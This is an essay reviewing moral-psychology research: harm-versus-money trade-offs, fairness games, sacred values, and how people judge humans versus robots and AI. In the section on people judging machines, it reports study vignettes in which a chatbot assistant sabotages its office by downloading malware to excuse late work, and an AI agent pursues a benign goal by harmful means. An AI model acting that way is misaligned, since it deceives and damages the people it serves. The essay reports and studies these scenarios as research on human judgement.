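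The decider is indifferent when ΔV is 0, which happens when the money per shock equals κ / (1 − κ). If money is in pounds, a κ of 0.2 means a price of 25p per shock, close to the average for the deciders' own pain, and a κ of 0.3 means about 43p, close to the average for the receiver's. Suppose a decider with these two weights can earn an extra £4 for 10 extra shocks. If the shocks are her own, ΔV is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2, and she tends to accept. If they are the receiver's, ΔV is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10, or −0.2, and she tends to refuse. The formula that turned the value of pushing into a probability also works here, usually with an added parameter for how consistently the person follows her values. Without that parameter, the formula gives a probability of about 77% that she accepts the shocks for herself and about 45% that she accepts them for the receiver.

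The same decider would readily accept £5 in exchange for three shocks to the receiver, since ΔV is then 2.6, so a person who is hyperaltruistic in this sense can still make a good deal of money from someone else's pain.

People wanted more money to add a shock than they would pay to remove one, which the short form also leaves out because it gives one price for both. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) gives the full model, which multiplies losses of money and increases in shocks by a loss-aversion parameter, λ (lambda). With a κ of 0.2 and a λ of 1.2, the decider asks 30p to add a shock and pays about 21p to remove one. These amounts are almost exactly what deciders asked and paid on average for their own shocks.

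The full model correctly predicted 84% of choices in one of the 2015 experiments and 85% in the other. Participants who took a placebo again put a higher price on others' pain than on their own, but the difference was only about 10p per shock, half what it had been in 2014. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reported a difference in the same direction in an online study with imaginary shocks, where participants chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials for a stranger and 37% for themselves. The finding that people ask for more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves therefore looks fairly solid, at least when they stand to gain money, but the evidence that they ask for twice as much is weaker.

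### Pain or tainted money

A κ measures an exchange rate between money and pain, so it can't show which of the two has changed in value. Suppose someone wants 30p for a shock to herself and 50p for a shock to a stranger. She would make the same choices whether she found the stranger's shock two-thirds worse than her own, or found both equally bad but felt that a pound earned from a stranger's pain was worth only 60p.

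Crockett and several of the same colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a 2017 brain-imaging study, which Yu and colleagues summarise. If hyperaltruistic people find others' pain especially bad, brain regions that respond to pain should react more strongly to others' shocks in those people. The researchers found no region that did so. But the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network, responded less to money earned by shocking others than to money earned by shocking oneself, and the difference was larger in more hyperaltruistic people.

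The lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps represent social norms, was most active when the harmful choice was one that a separate group of people considered especially blameworthy, typically because it caused a lot of pain for very little money. Its activity was also coupled with that of the striatum. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral norms make ill-gotten money less tempting, so people don't constantly have to resist it. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is correlational. The striatum may instead respond less because a person has already decided not to take the money.

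In an experiment without brain scans, *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) asked 63 people to accept or reject combinations of money and shocks. When another person received both the money and the shocks, participants gave harm about as much weight as money, just as they did when they kept the money and the other person received the shocks. When both the money and the shocks were their own, they gave money more weight. Distaste for profiting from someone else's pain can't explain participants' caution when the other person received the money too.

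Crockett and colleagues had suggested another explanation in 2015. A decider knows how bad ten shocks are for her but can only guess how bad they are for a stranger, so she is more cautious about shocking the stranger. This fits the result from Volz and colleagues better. If it is right, κ for others partly measures uncertainty, and a decider's κ could fall as she learns more about the receiver, even if she is no less kind.

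### How the weights shift

Volz and colleagues also reversed the usual trade by asking participants to take shocks so that another person would get money. Participants accepted fewer of these offers than in any other condition. The weights from this condition did not correlate with those from the others, so people who gave up a lot of money to spare a stranger pain were no more likely than anyone else to take shocks to earn a stranger money. A κ for others is therefore a poor measure of general altruism.

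A small change to the standard task can make the effect disappear. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) gave 80 people the usual choices and a version in which more shocks meant losing less money instead of gaining more. Participants had a higher κ for others than for themselves when they could gain money, but not when they were trying to avoid a loss. The change came from the weight they gave to shocks. The difference between how they weighed money when the shocks were for themselves and when they were for the other person was about the same in both versions.

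In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave some participants oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. In the loss version, these participants again preferred to spare others, and they were also more likely to think of the task as harming someone. This suggests that how people see their choice affects how much weight they give to the same shock. Someone who thinks she is protecting her own money may not feel that she is profiting from another person's pain.

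Drugs can also change the size of the weights. In the 2015 experiments, people who took citalopram, an antidepressant that enhances serotonin function, valued their own pain at 60p per shock, compared with 35p for those on a placebo. For a stranger's pain, the values were 73p and 44p. The drug did not change pain thresholds. It raised both values by a similar proportion, so it probably affects how much weight people give to harm in general rather than moral concern in particular.

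The economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer studied people who are generous towards individuals but selfish towards large groups. In Technology Networks' *Generous people are still happy to steal from a group*, he says that many people might significantly harm a fairly large number of others for personal gain, and that €100 may be enough in Western societies. Multiplying a price per victim by the number of victims would miss this difference between individuals and groups.

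A good fit also doesn't prove that people multiply and subtract in their heads. Someone might follow the rule "never hurt a stranger for less than 50p a shock" without weighing each offer. She would make the same choices as a person with a κ of one third who did weigh each one, so fitting the model would give both the same κ. The two could choose differently if the rule didn't cover an offer, such as one that paid in favours. Brain scans and response times can make one account more plausible than another, but choices alone are consistent with many possible processes.

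### Dividing ten units

Economists measure concern for fairness with similar trades. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

People rarely play this way. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) combined results from earlier experiments and found that 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, while fewer than 4% were below 20%. Responders often rejected low offers. Offers stayed high even in an Indonesian experiment where players divided the equivalent of three months' income.

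In the ultimatum game, rejections are better evidence of a concern for fairness than generous offers are, because a responder who refuses 2 units out of 10 gives up money and gets none in return. A proposer who offers 5 may care about fairness or may only fear a refusal.

Fehr and Schmidt explained these results by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that people will pay to reduce. For two players, the formula is:

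U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

U is a player's utility (overall satisfaction), x is that player's money and y is the other player's. The expression max(y − x, 0) is the gap when the other player has more, and zero otherwise. The weight α (not a learning rate here) is how much the player dislikes being behind, and β (beta) is how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1. They thought it very implausible that anyone would have a β of 1, because that person would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead over another player.

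Suppose a proposer has 10 units and offers 2 to a responder whose dislike of being behind, α, is 0.5. If she accepts, she is 6 units behind and her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6, or −1. If she refuses, both players get nothing and her utility is 0, so she refuses. An offer of 3 gives her 3 − 0.5 × 4, or 1, so she accepts. Her threshold is 2.5 units. In general, a responder refuses any share below α / (1 + 2α) of the total, so a few choices can measure her α. If she refuses 2 units and accepts 3, it must be between one third and three quarters.

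If the proposer knows that she will accept 2.5, his offer depends on his β. If his β is 0.2, keeping 7.5 gives him a utility of 7.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.5, which is more than the 5 he would get from an equal split. If his β is 0.6, keeping 7.5 gives him a utility of only 4.5, so he offers half. A proposer who doesn't know the responder's α may offer nearly half for purely selfish reasons, so his β is hard to infer from his offer.

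The model can also explain why people who insist on fairness in one setting seem to ignore it in another. In a market version of the game, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could take only the highest. In each of four countries, the responder was getting almost the whole sum within about six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt showed that this would happen even if every proposer strongly disliked inequality, because a proposer who held out for an equal split would lose to a higher bid and the outcome would be just as unequal. The same weights can therefore explain behavior in both games, but an observer who saw only the market game might wrongly conclude that nobody cared about fairness.

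But the formula contains only amounts of money. If a lottery machine had chosen an 8–2 split, the responder would face the same inequality, so the formula predicts that she would refuse it just as often. A responder who refuses in order to punish a greedy proposer has no reason to punish a machine, and she would gain 2 units by accepting. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter but left them out to keep the mathematics manageable. In a later review, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) discussed revenge and whom people compare themselves with. In a laboratory, people usually compare themselves with the other players. The shopper who learns about the shoe factory could compare herself with its workers, its owners or other shoppers, and the formula would give a different result for each.

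### Fairness in different societies

Fehr and Schmidt noted that responders in the United States and Slovenia rejected offers significantly more often than responders in Japan and Israel. Differences between small-scale societies can be much larger. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues found average offers of about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and of more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out offers above half, because they leave the proposer with less money and also create inequality.

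*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports three experiments in 15 populations that tried to explain such differences. The researchers measured how much a community depended on markets by the share of its calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Communities that bought more of their food made fairer offers, and larger communities punished unfairness more. They theorize that societies grew and spread partly because their norms and institutions let strangers deal with each other successfully.

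The correlation fits that theory, but it could also arise because fair-minded communities find it easier to develop markets. Or people used to shops may apply a norm for dealing with anonymous strangers and cash that has little to do with how they share meat with their neighbours. Either way, researchers can't treat α and β measured in one country as facts about all human beings.

### Counting lives

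Researchers can't offer people real trades in human lives, so they ask for judgements about hypothetical ones. In 2010, Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save a larger group. They varied the size of the group and the chance that its members would die if nobody acted. If a group of ten people has a 40% chance of dying, the sacrifice prevents four deaths on average and causes one. If the chance is 5%, it prevents only half a death on average, so it causes more deaths than it prevents.

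Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum varied with this combination of number and probability, which Shenhav and Greene called expected moral value. Activity in the right anterior insula varied with probability. Because the same regions play similar roles when people choose between amounts of money, Shenhav and Greene concluded that moral judgement uses general valuation circuits. A decade later, Greene and Young (2020) wrote that none of the brain systems known to shape moral thinking appeared to be specific to morality.

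*Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* (2021) tested this idea more directly by comparing choices about whose life to save or harm with choices about money. Models with the same structure fitted both kinds of choice about equally well, as general valuation would predict. But brain scans linked the value of lives to different areas from the value of money. The researchers cautioned that they had shown only that the areas linked to lives represent moral values more than financial ones. The two findings are compatible if the brain performs the same kind of calculation in several places. The term "general" would then describe the calculation better than the brain circuit that performs it.

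### Values people refuse to sell

All these methods assume that people will trade. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) studied sacred values, which people typically refuse to exchange for material benefits. Participants in a brain scanner chose between opposing statements about themselves, some about trivial preferences and others about matters such as killing an innocent person. Afterwards, they could earn up to $100 per statement by signing a document stating the opposite of their choice. The researchers counted a statement as sacred if the participant refused to put it up for sale.

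The left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex were more active for sacred statements. Berns and colleagues associated these regions with retrieving rules, and concluded that people deal with sacred values by looking up what is right or wrong, without weighing gains and losses. However, both regions have other functions, so their activity is only indirect evidence of rule-following. The experiment measured whether people would sign a false statement about themselves, not whether they would commit the act it described.

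Later research offers some support. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), 30 supporters of an associate of Al Qaeda rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They answered faster about sacred values and showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate reasoning, as one would expect from people who don't stop to weigh the costs. But as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) points out, researchers chose the participants in such studies for their extreme views, which limits what the results can predict about anyone else.

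The location of the brain activity doesn't settle the matter either. The 2025 review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* places the processing of sacred values partly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Shenhav and Greene had found activity related to expected moral value.

Refusals are also hard to interpret because every experiment has a largest offer. Someone who turns down $100 might refuse any sum, or might accept $150. In the shock experiments, a decider who refused £20 for one extra shock to the receiver would have a κ above 0.95, but the experiment could not measure how far above. A κ of 1 would misdescribe a sacred value, because money would then have no weight and the decider would pay any sum to spare the receiver a single shock. Many people who would never sell a friend's secret would not spend their life savings to protect it. To describe them, a model would need a rule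 against the sale as well as a weight on the harm.

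## How people judge those who act, whether human or machine

A price per shock describes how much a person minds causing harm herself, but people also judge what others do. Psychologists have asked people how bad an action was, whether it was permissible, how wrong it was, and how much blame the agent deserved, and have tended to call all the answers "moral judgements". In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) argues that this makes it hard to generalise from one study to the next, and sorts the answers into evaluations, norm judgements, wrongness judgements and blame.

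### One wrong drug, four judgements

Suppose a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug, and the patient spends a week in intensive care. In one version, she confuses two vials that look alike. In the other, she hates the patient and chooses the drug on purpose.

Judging both events to be bad is an evaluation, and people can evaluate almost anything, including a broken leg or an unfunny joke. The first signs of an evaluation appear in brain recordings within 300 to 600 milliseconds, probably before an observer has worked out what the nurse intended. Evaluations draw mainly on the behaviour and its outcome, and they can change as the observer learns more.

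Norm judgements, such as "Nurses must check the label before every injection," concern what people may, must or must not do. People mostly make them about actions that someone could still choose or avoid, and use them to teach, warn and persuade. The rule about labels is the same in both versions of the story because it doesn't mention any particular nurse's reasons.

The deliberate injection is morally wrong, but most people would hesitate to say that of the mix-up. Malle checked 100 random uses of "morally wrong" in a large collection of American English, and only one arguably described unintentional behaviour. Wrongness also depends on why the agent acted. A father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Likewise, many people would no longer call the injection wrong if the nurse knowingly gave an unprescribed drug because the patient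 was dying and the right one had run out.

Blame is directed at a person, and the nurse can deserve it in either version. Observers usually ask first whether she caused the harm, and then whether she meant to. If she did, they consider her reasons. If she didn't, they consider whether she could have prevented the harm and whether she should have. A nurse who skipped checking the label to save time could have prevented it, and checking was her job, so observers may blame her heavily for an accident. If the pharmacy had put the wrong label on the vial, they would blame her little or not at all. People can make these judgements quickly, in about 1.6 seconds.

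The evidence that people separate all four kinds of judgement is uneven. In one study that Malle reviews, how bad people thought a theft was depended on how close they were to the thief, but they thought it equally wrong whoever did it. In a 2015 trolley experiment, 65% of participants said that diverting the train was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of the participants who were asked about wrongness should have called it wrong, but 49% did. Other researchers have found nearly identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle replies that they asked only about completed actions and used rating scales for every question, which may have encouraged people to treat the questions alike. He may be right, but the evidence that norm judgements differ from wrongness judgements is fairly weak, and weaker than the evidence that wrongness differs from blame.

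### Intention and outcome

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) compares two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. Hal skids into a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter skids in the same way but kills a girl, and he faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their behavior seems equally wrong, yet it would be strange to fine both or imprison both.

Cushman tested whether people generally judge this way. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and either believes that the heat will travel down the metal or doesn't. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings. He put each of four questions to a separate group of 160 volunteers, who answered on a seven-point scale. He then calculated how much of the variation in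 the average ratings came from the agent's belief, the agent's desire and the outcome.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether anyone got hurt hardly affected how wrong people judged an act to be, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in how much blame and punishment they assigned. The actor's beliefs and desires together explained about three times as much of that variation. Belief mattered most for every question. Cushman finds this intuitive, since someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisonous does wrong even if she wishes the guest no harm.

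The percentages depend on the stories. The outcome might explain a larger percentage when it ranges from no harm to a death, as it did for Hal and Peter, than when it ranges from no harm to a burned hand.

In a further experiment, Cushman changed the versions in which Jenny does no harm. The partner still lets go in time, but then picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this version than when the partner escaped unhurt. This is odd, because she had done the same thing and the partner was worse off.

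Cushman explains it with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and examine the agent's state of mind. When the partner gets burned by other means, people look for the cause and find that it wasn't Jenny, which partly offsets her bad intention. When nobody gets hurt, they don't look for a cause, so nothing offsets her intention. Malle's explanation for the results in the table is simpler. He argues that people naturally blame a person "for what happened", but hardly anyone asks "How wrong was what happened?" This fits the difference between wrongness and blame, but it doesn't obviously explain why a second accident should help Jenny.

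Outcomes can also affect judgments of wrongness indirectly. An observer who hears that the patient nearly died may decide that the nurse must have known she was being careless. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental States*, call this backwards inference, from the outcome to the agent's state of mind.

A dataset that records only "bad" or "wrong" therefore merges different judgements. If annotators label both the deliberate and the mistaken injection "bad", a machine that learns from those labels can't distinguish malice from a mix-up. If they label only the deliberate injection "wrong", the machine may learn nothing about checking vials. Blame ratings would give it a reason to check, but they also partly record luck, because people assign more blame for the same careless injection if the patient reacts badly. Norm judgements and estimates of likely harm seem more useful to a machine that has to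 choose an action before the outcome is known. A program that helps a hospital review complaints would need something closer to blame. If 60% of annotators call an action wrong, the other 40% may disagree with them about morality or may have interpreted the question differently.

### Robots and people in the same dilemma

In 2015, Malle and several colleagues published the first comparison of moral judgements about humans and robots. In two online experiments, 316 participants judged a person or a robot that could sacrifice one life to save several others. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for the robot, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot did it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost as much for holding back as for acting.

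In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three further studies with a sharper contrast. People blamed humans more for acting than for failing to act, but did the reverse for robots. When a robot looked more human, their judgments of it were closer to their judgments of humans.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States. In another study by Komatsu and colleagues, neither the type of agent nor its choice affected judgements of wrongness. These results may not conflict, because people can think two actions equally wrong and still blame the agents differently.

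Researchers soon found that the difference in how people judge humans and machines depends on the situation. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a 2019 study in which a human pilot or an artificial agent had to decide whether to launch a missile strike that targeted terrorists but might kill a child. People blamed the pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. Superiors had ordered the strike, so a likely explanation is that people more readily excuse a pilot than a machine for following orders.

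*Innocence over utilitarianism*, which covers eight experiments with 3,752 participants and a survey of about 19,000 people, reports evidence that people do not always want machines to save as many lives as possible. Its participants considered a rescue at sea in which there was time to save either one innocent victim or the two people who had caused the accident, and they judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent victim. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept either choice from a human lifeguard. The trolley results might suggest that people want machines to save the most lives, but in those cases saving more people always meant acting and saving fewer always meant doing nothing. Participants may therefore have objected to a robot's inaction rather than to how few people it saved.

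Medical decisions produce another pattern. In 2025, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, reported eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the basic story, a man has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up. A human or a robot doctor either turns off his life support or leaves it on. People approved less of turning it off when the robot did it than when the human did, but judged the two alike when they left it on. The difference remained when the AI only recommended the decision to a human, but disappeared when the patient was conscious and asked to die.

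The effect was small. In the first experiment, with 628 participants, the type of doctor explained about 2% of the variation in approval left after accounting for the other factors. Laakasuo and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, but none held consistently, and they ask readers to treat the whole series as exploratory.

A simple dislike of machines in moral roles does not easily explain these results. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found such a dislike in nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, and attributed it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. If this dislike were the whole explanation, people should also have approved less of a robot that left Andy's life support on than of a human who did the same. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that no existing theory predicts when people will judge humans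 and machines differently.

People do not consistently blame machines more or less than humans. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises a study by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer in which participants blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for choosing a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. Findings about self-driving cars conflict. Participants held the car less responsible than a human driver in one study but judged it more harshly in another.

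A more recent experiment, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), concerned an AI agent whose user gave it a harmless goal. The agent chose harmful means, and people lost money. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the loss, with average ratings of 67.9 and 38.1, a fairly large difference of 0.69 standard deviations. But the user had done nothing wrong, so a human employee who chose the same means might have received just as much blame.

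### One assistant's sabotage

People may also judge a whole group by what one member does. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compares this spillover for humans and AI systems. In the first experiment, 720 American participants each read about either a human personal assistant or a chatbot assistant. In the immoral version, the assistant downloads malicious software so that the damage will excuse its late work, and its colleagues get into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloads ordinary software and does its job.

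Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do immoral things such as breaking the law. They answered the same questions about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. Malle would class these ratings as inferences about character, which he distinguishes from judgements of wrongness and blame because they concern what an agent is like rather than a particular event.

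The second experiment had 684 participants and used the same story, but called the assistant Ezal, a name that could belong to a person or a machine. Participants rated both humans in general and AIs in general.

| Group | Rating after neutral conduct | Rating after sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

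In the first experiment, sabotage damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In the second, an artificial Ezal made people think worse of AIs in general, but a human Ezal had no significant effect on what they thought of humanity. This difference between AIs and humans explained about 4% of the variation that the other factors did not account for. Sabotage by the artificial Ezal also made people less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern, lowering the average from 4.28 to 3.65.

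Manoli and colleagues describe the result as people judging AIs more harshly than humans, which is true of how much the ratings changed but not of the ratings themselves. Even after the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They also thought worse of the human Ezal than of the artificial one. Manoli and colleagues write that in the first experiment the chatbot's own rating rose more than the human assistant's, but by their averages the human's rose more, from 2.67 to 5.30, compared with 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot.

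The second experiment also differed from the first by giving the assistant a name, widening the group from assistants to everyone, and asking about humans and AIs together. Any of these changes could have kept the human Ezal from lowering people's opinion of humans in general. Still, earlier research on government welfare programmes found a similar tendency. An algorithm's mistake lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than an official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

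Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and don't yet have enough experience of them to hold stable opinions. When someone has little experience, one bad case can change their opinion more. Suppose a woman has worked with 200 people, 20 of whom were dishonest. One more dishonest colleague raises the rate from 10% to about 10.4% (21 in 201). If she has used five AI systems without trouble and the sixth sabotages her office, the rate rises from zero to about 17% (one in six), even though she applies the same standard to both. Generalising may even be sensible when two assistants run on the same underlying model, although "AIs in general" covers far more than that.

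### Whether machines need their own standard

If people condemn a robot for a choice they would accept from a person, many may condemn a robot designed to follow the standards people apply to each other. Designers could instead use the standards people hold for machines, but the results from rescues and hospitals suggest this would be difficult, because a rule such as "save the greater number" would meet some of people's expectations of robots and violate others.

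Malle reports that people's blame depended on the different justifications they allowed to humans and machines, but their views about what the agent should do did not. If people think that a drone and a pilot should make the same choice, but would blame them to different degrees, those judgements give a designer no reason to program the drone to choose differently. The 2015 experiments provide a stronger case for a separate standard, because people considered the sacrifice itself more permissible for a robot.

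People may judge a human, an AI system in the same position and the system's designers differently. Chen and Xie (2026) reach this conclusion in *The Alignment Target Problem*, after giving 1,002 American adults a case about a runaway mine train. Chen and Xie also conclude that people apply stricter moral constraints when they can see the human role. For example, a robot's choice might seem acceptable until someone mentions the engineers who programmed it. Chen and Xie ask which of these judgements should guide the design of artificial moral agents, and whether they can be reconciled.

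A sceptic could reply that all these expectations reflect unfamiliarity and will change as people get used to AI. Some of the evidence fits this. Laakasuo and colleagues found that doubts about the robot doctor's competence, and about whether anyone could explain its decisions, accounted for part of the difference in approval. Those doubts could fade if hospitals used such systems successfully for years. Only about a quarter of participants in Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, and a fifth in their second, used AI or robots at work, so many of them knew the technology they were judging mostly from outside work.

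None of these experiments followed the same people as they gained experience, so they can't show that the differences will fade. Comparing the 2015 results with those from 2025 doesn't help much, because both the stories and the public had changed. Some differences might also remain after people become familiar with machines. Malle thinks that people blame one another partly to regulate future behaviour, which works on a nurse who can feel ashamed and be more careful. Someone who understood a machine perfectly might see little point in blaming it, and instead blame the company that could fix it.

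People could also draw the wrong lesson from experience. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) note that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but argue that this is largely because developers deliberately train them to. Someone who has used only systems trained this way may come to expect any intelligent machine to behave well, even one without that training.

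## Whether moral cognition is a form of valuation

Someone who hates the thought of pushing a man off a bridge, wants 50p for each shock a stranger receives, and blames a careless nurse is treating each of these things as bad. Haas thinks the same kind of process lies behind all such reactions and much of the rest of mental life. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) takes up the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the problem with classical computers is that they "don't give a damn". A payroll program can record that nobody got paid, but the outcome doesn't matter to it. According to Haas, minds represent how things are and also keep assessing how well things are going relative to some goal, such as staying alive or getting coffee.

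Haas calls valuation subpersonal, meaning that a mechanism inside the person carries it out. People don't decide to find the smell of coffee attractive, for example. Valuation depends on goals and context, varies between people, and applies to almost anything, including objects, actions, policies and a person's own moods.

Haas's notion of valuation includes both stored values and values worked out on the spot. For example, a newcomer to London who reads that a station on her route is closed assigns the route a lower value without trying it. Haas's notion is much broader than the stored aversion to pushing in Cushman's theory, so evidence that people respond to more than their stored aversions doesn't count against it.

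Haas argues that the function of valuation is to solve the selection problem. A mind can't look at, remember and do everything at once, so it has to keep selecting, and values guide what it selects. Many of these values come from the past, so people often can't choose on the spot what will move them. For example, a smoker who resolved this morning to quit may still notice every open packet.

### Pictures, memory and psychopathy

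The most surprising evidence concerns vision. In experiments on binocular rivalry, researchers show each eye a different picture, such as a face to one and a house to the other. People see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again. Haas cites studies in which people were more likely to see a picture first, or saw it for longer, if it was associated with a reward. When one picture was associated with a punishment, people saw more of the other one.

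Haas uses the punishment result against predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. A punishment gives the brain information about a picture, just as a reward does, and a threat seems at least as important to see as a reward. This counts against a defense that supporters of the theory might offer, that a reward simply gives the brain more information about a picture.

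This is good evidence that value can affect what people see, but it may not tell us much about ordinary vision. Outside a laboratory, a person's two eyes rarely receive unrelated pictures, and value may affect what people see only when they do. People may also pay more attention to the rewarded picture, which could keep them seeing it. Haas could accept this explanation, because she thinks reward guides attention as well, but the experiment would then be evidence more about attention than perception.

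Haas also draws on evidence from Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system. People are more likely to remember to do something later if they will earn money for it. If this kind of memory depends on valuation, Parkinson's patients should be worse at it. Many studies find that they are, although Haas notes some that complicate this finding. But Parkinson's also impairs planning, which could cause the same memory problems.

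Psychopathy has a closer connection with morality. Many researchers regard it as a disorder of empathy, but Haas suggests that it is a disorder of valuation, in which people fail to predict bad outcomes or to learn from them. The two views lead to different predictions when there is nobody to feel sorry for. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks, some of which pay large wins but lose money over time. A lack of empathy shouldn't make anyone worse at this. Haas cites a study in which psychopaths performed worse, even after the researchers controlled for other deficits.

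Psychopaths may therefore have trouble learning from losses, but they could also lack empathy, and Blair's theory already combined the two. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, the philosopher May counts the same difficulty in learning from punishment as a defect of reasoning, along with psychopaths' poor attention and delusions of grandeur. He retells the case of a burglar who found an elderly man at home, beat him unconscious because he wouldn't "shut up", and then napped on the sofa until the police woke him. The burglar may have felt nothing for his victim, given no weight to the prospect of prison, or failed to draw the obvious conclusion that he should leave. All of these descriptions fit, so such cases do little to decide between the theories.

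### How much of the mind is evaluative

Haas distinguishes two theses and defends only the weaker one. It holds that minds evaluate as well as think, and that they do so at a fundamental level. This goes beyond the familiar point that people have desires, because Haas holds that evaluation also affects what people perceive, remember and believe.

She compares the weaker thesis to the claim that lots of swans are white. A single black swan wouldn't refute that claim, but a meaningful number would. To challenge the thesis, researchers would have to find enough cases in which the mind selects something and valuation clearly plays no part.

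Such cases may be hard to identify in practice. When people try to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in purple, they have to override an impulse to read the word. If paying them to ignore the word didn't weaken this impulse at all, that would look like selection without valuation. But a defender could reply that years of reading have given words a high stored value, which a small payment can't change. Researchers would need to agree beforehand on which changes in reward ought to affect a capacity, and how quickly, because otherwise almost any result can be made to fit the valuation view.

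One of the two versions of the stronger thesis, which Haas calls the scope commitment, is that valuation guides all selection in the mind. A single counterexample would refute it, and Haas expects that some exist, because evolution probably left the mind with capacities that arose as by-products and have little to do with value.

The other version is the priority commitment, which holds that thinking itself depends on evaluating. On this view, people have the memories and beliefs they do because of what is better or worse for them. For example, some people might remember a traumatic event in extraordinary detail because they can't yet tell which details will matter in future. Haas finds this sort of explanation appealing, but worries that one could describe any behaviour as an attempt to maximise reward, so that no evidence could count against the theory. She also thinks that explaining everything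 by one principle tends to lose detail.

The weaker thesis is also more modest than the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021. They conjectured that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will develop most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Haas's thesis concerns what valuation does in minds that already exist. Someone can accept it and still doubt that a machine would develop moral understanding just from collecting reward.

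### Moral valuationism

If values guide nearly everything people choose, they presumably guide moral choices too, but in the same way that they guide the choice of a sandwich. Haas makes a more specific claim in a draft paper on moral valuationism, her term for the view that valuation explains the characteristic features of moral cognition. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, lists no published version.

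One of these features is moral dumbfounding. In a story by Jonathan Haidt, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and are both happy about it afterwards. Many people say this is wrong and give reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk of a disabled child. When they run out of reasons, they still say it is wrong. If a subpersonal process assigned a low value to incest long ago, people could feel sure of their verdict without knowing where it came from.

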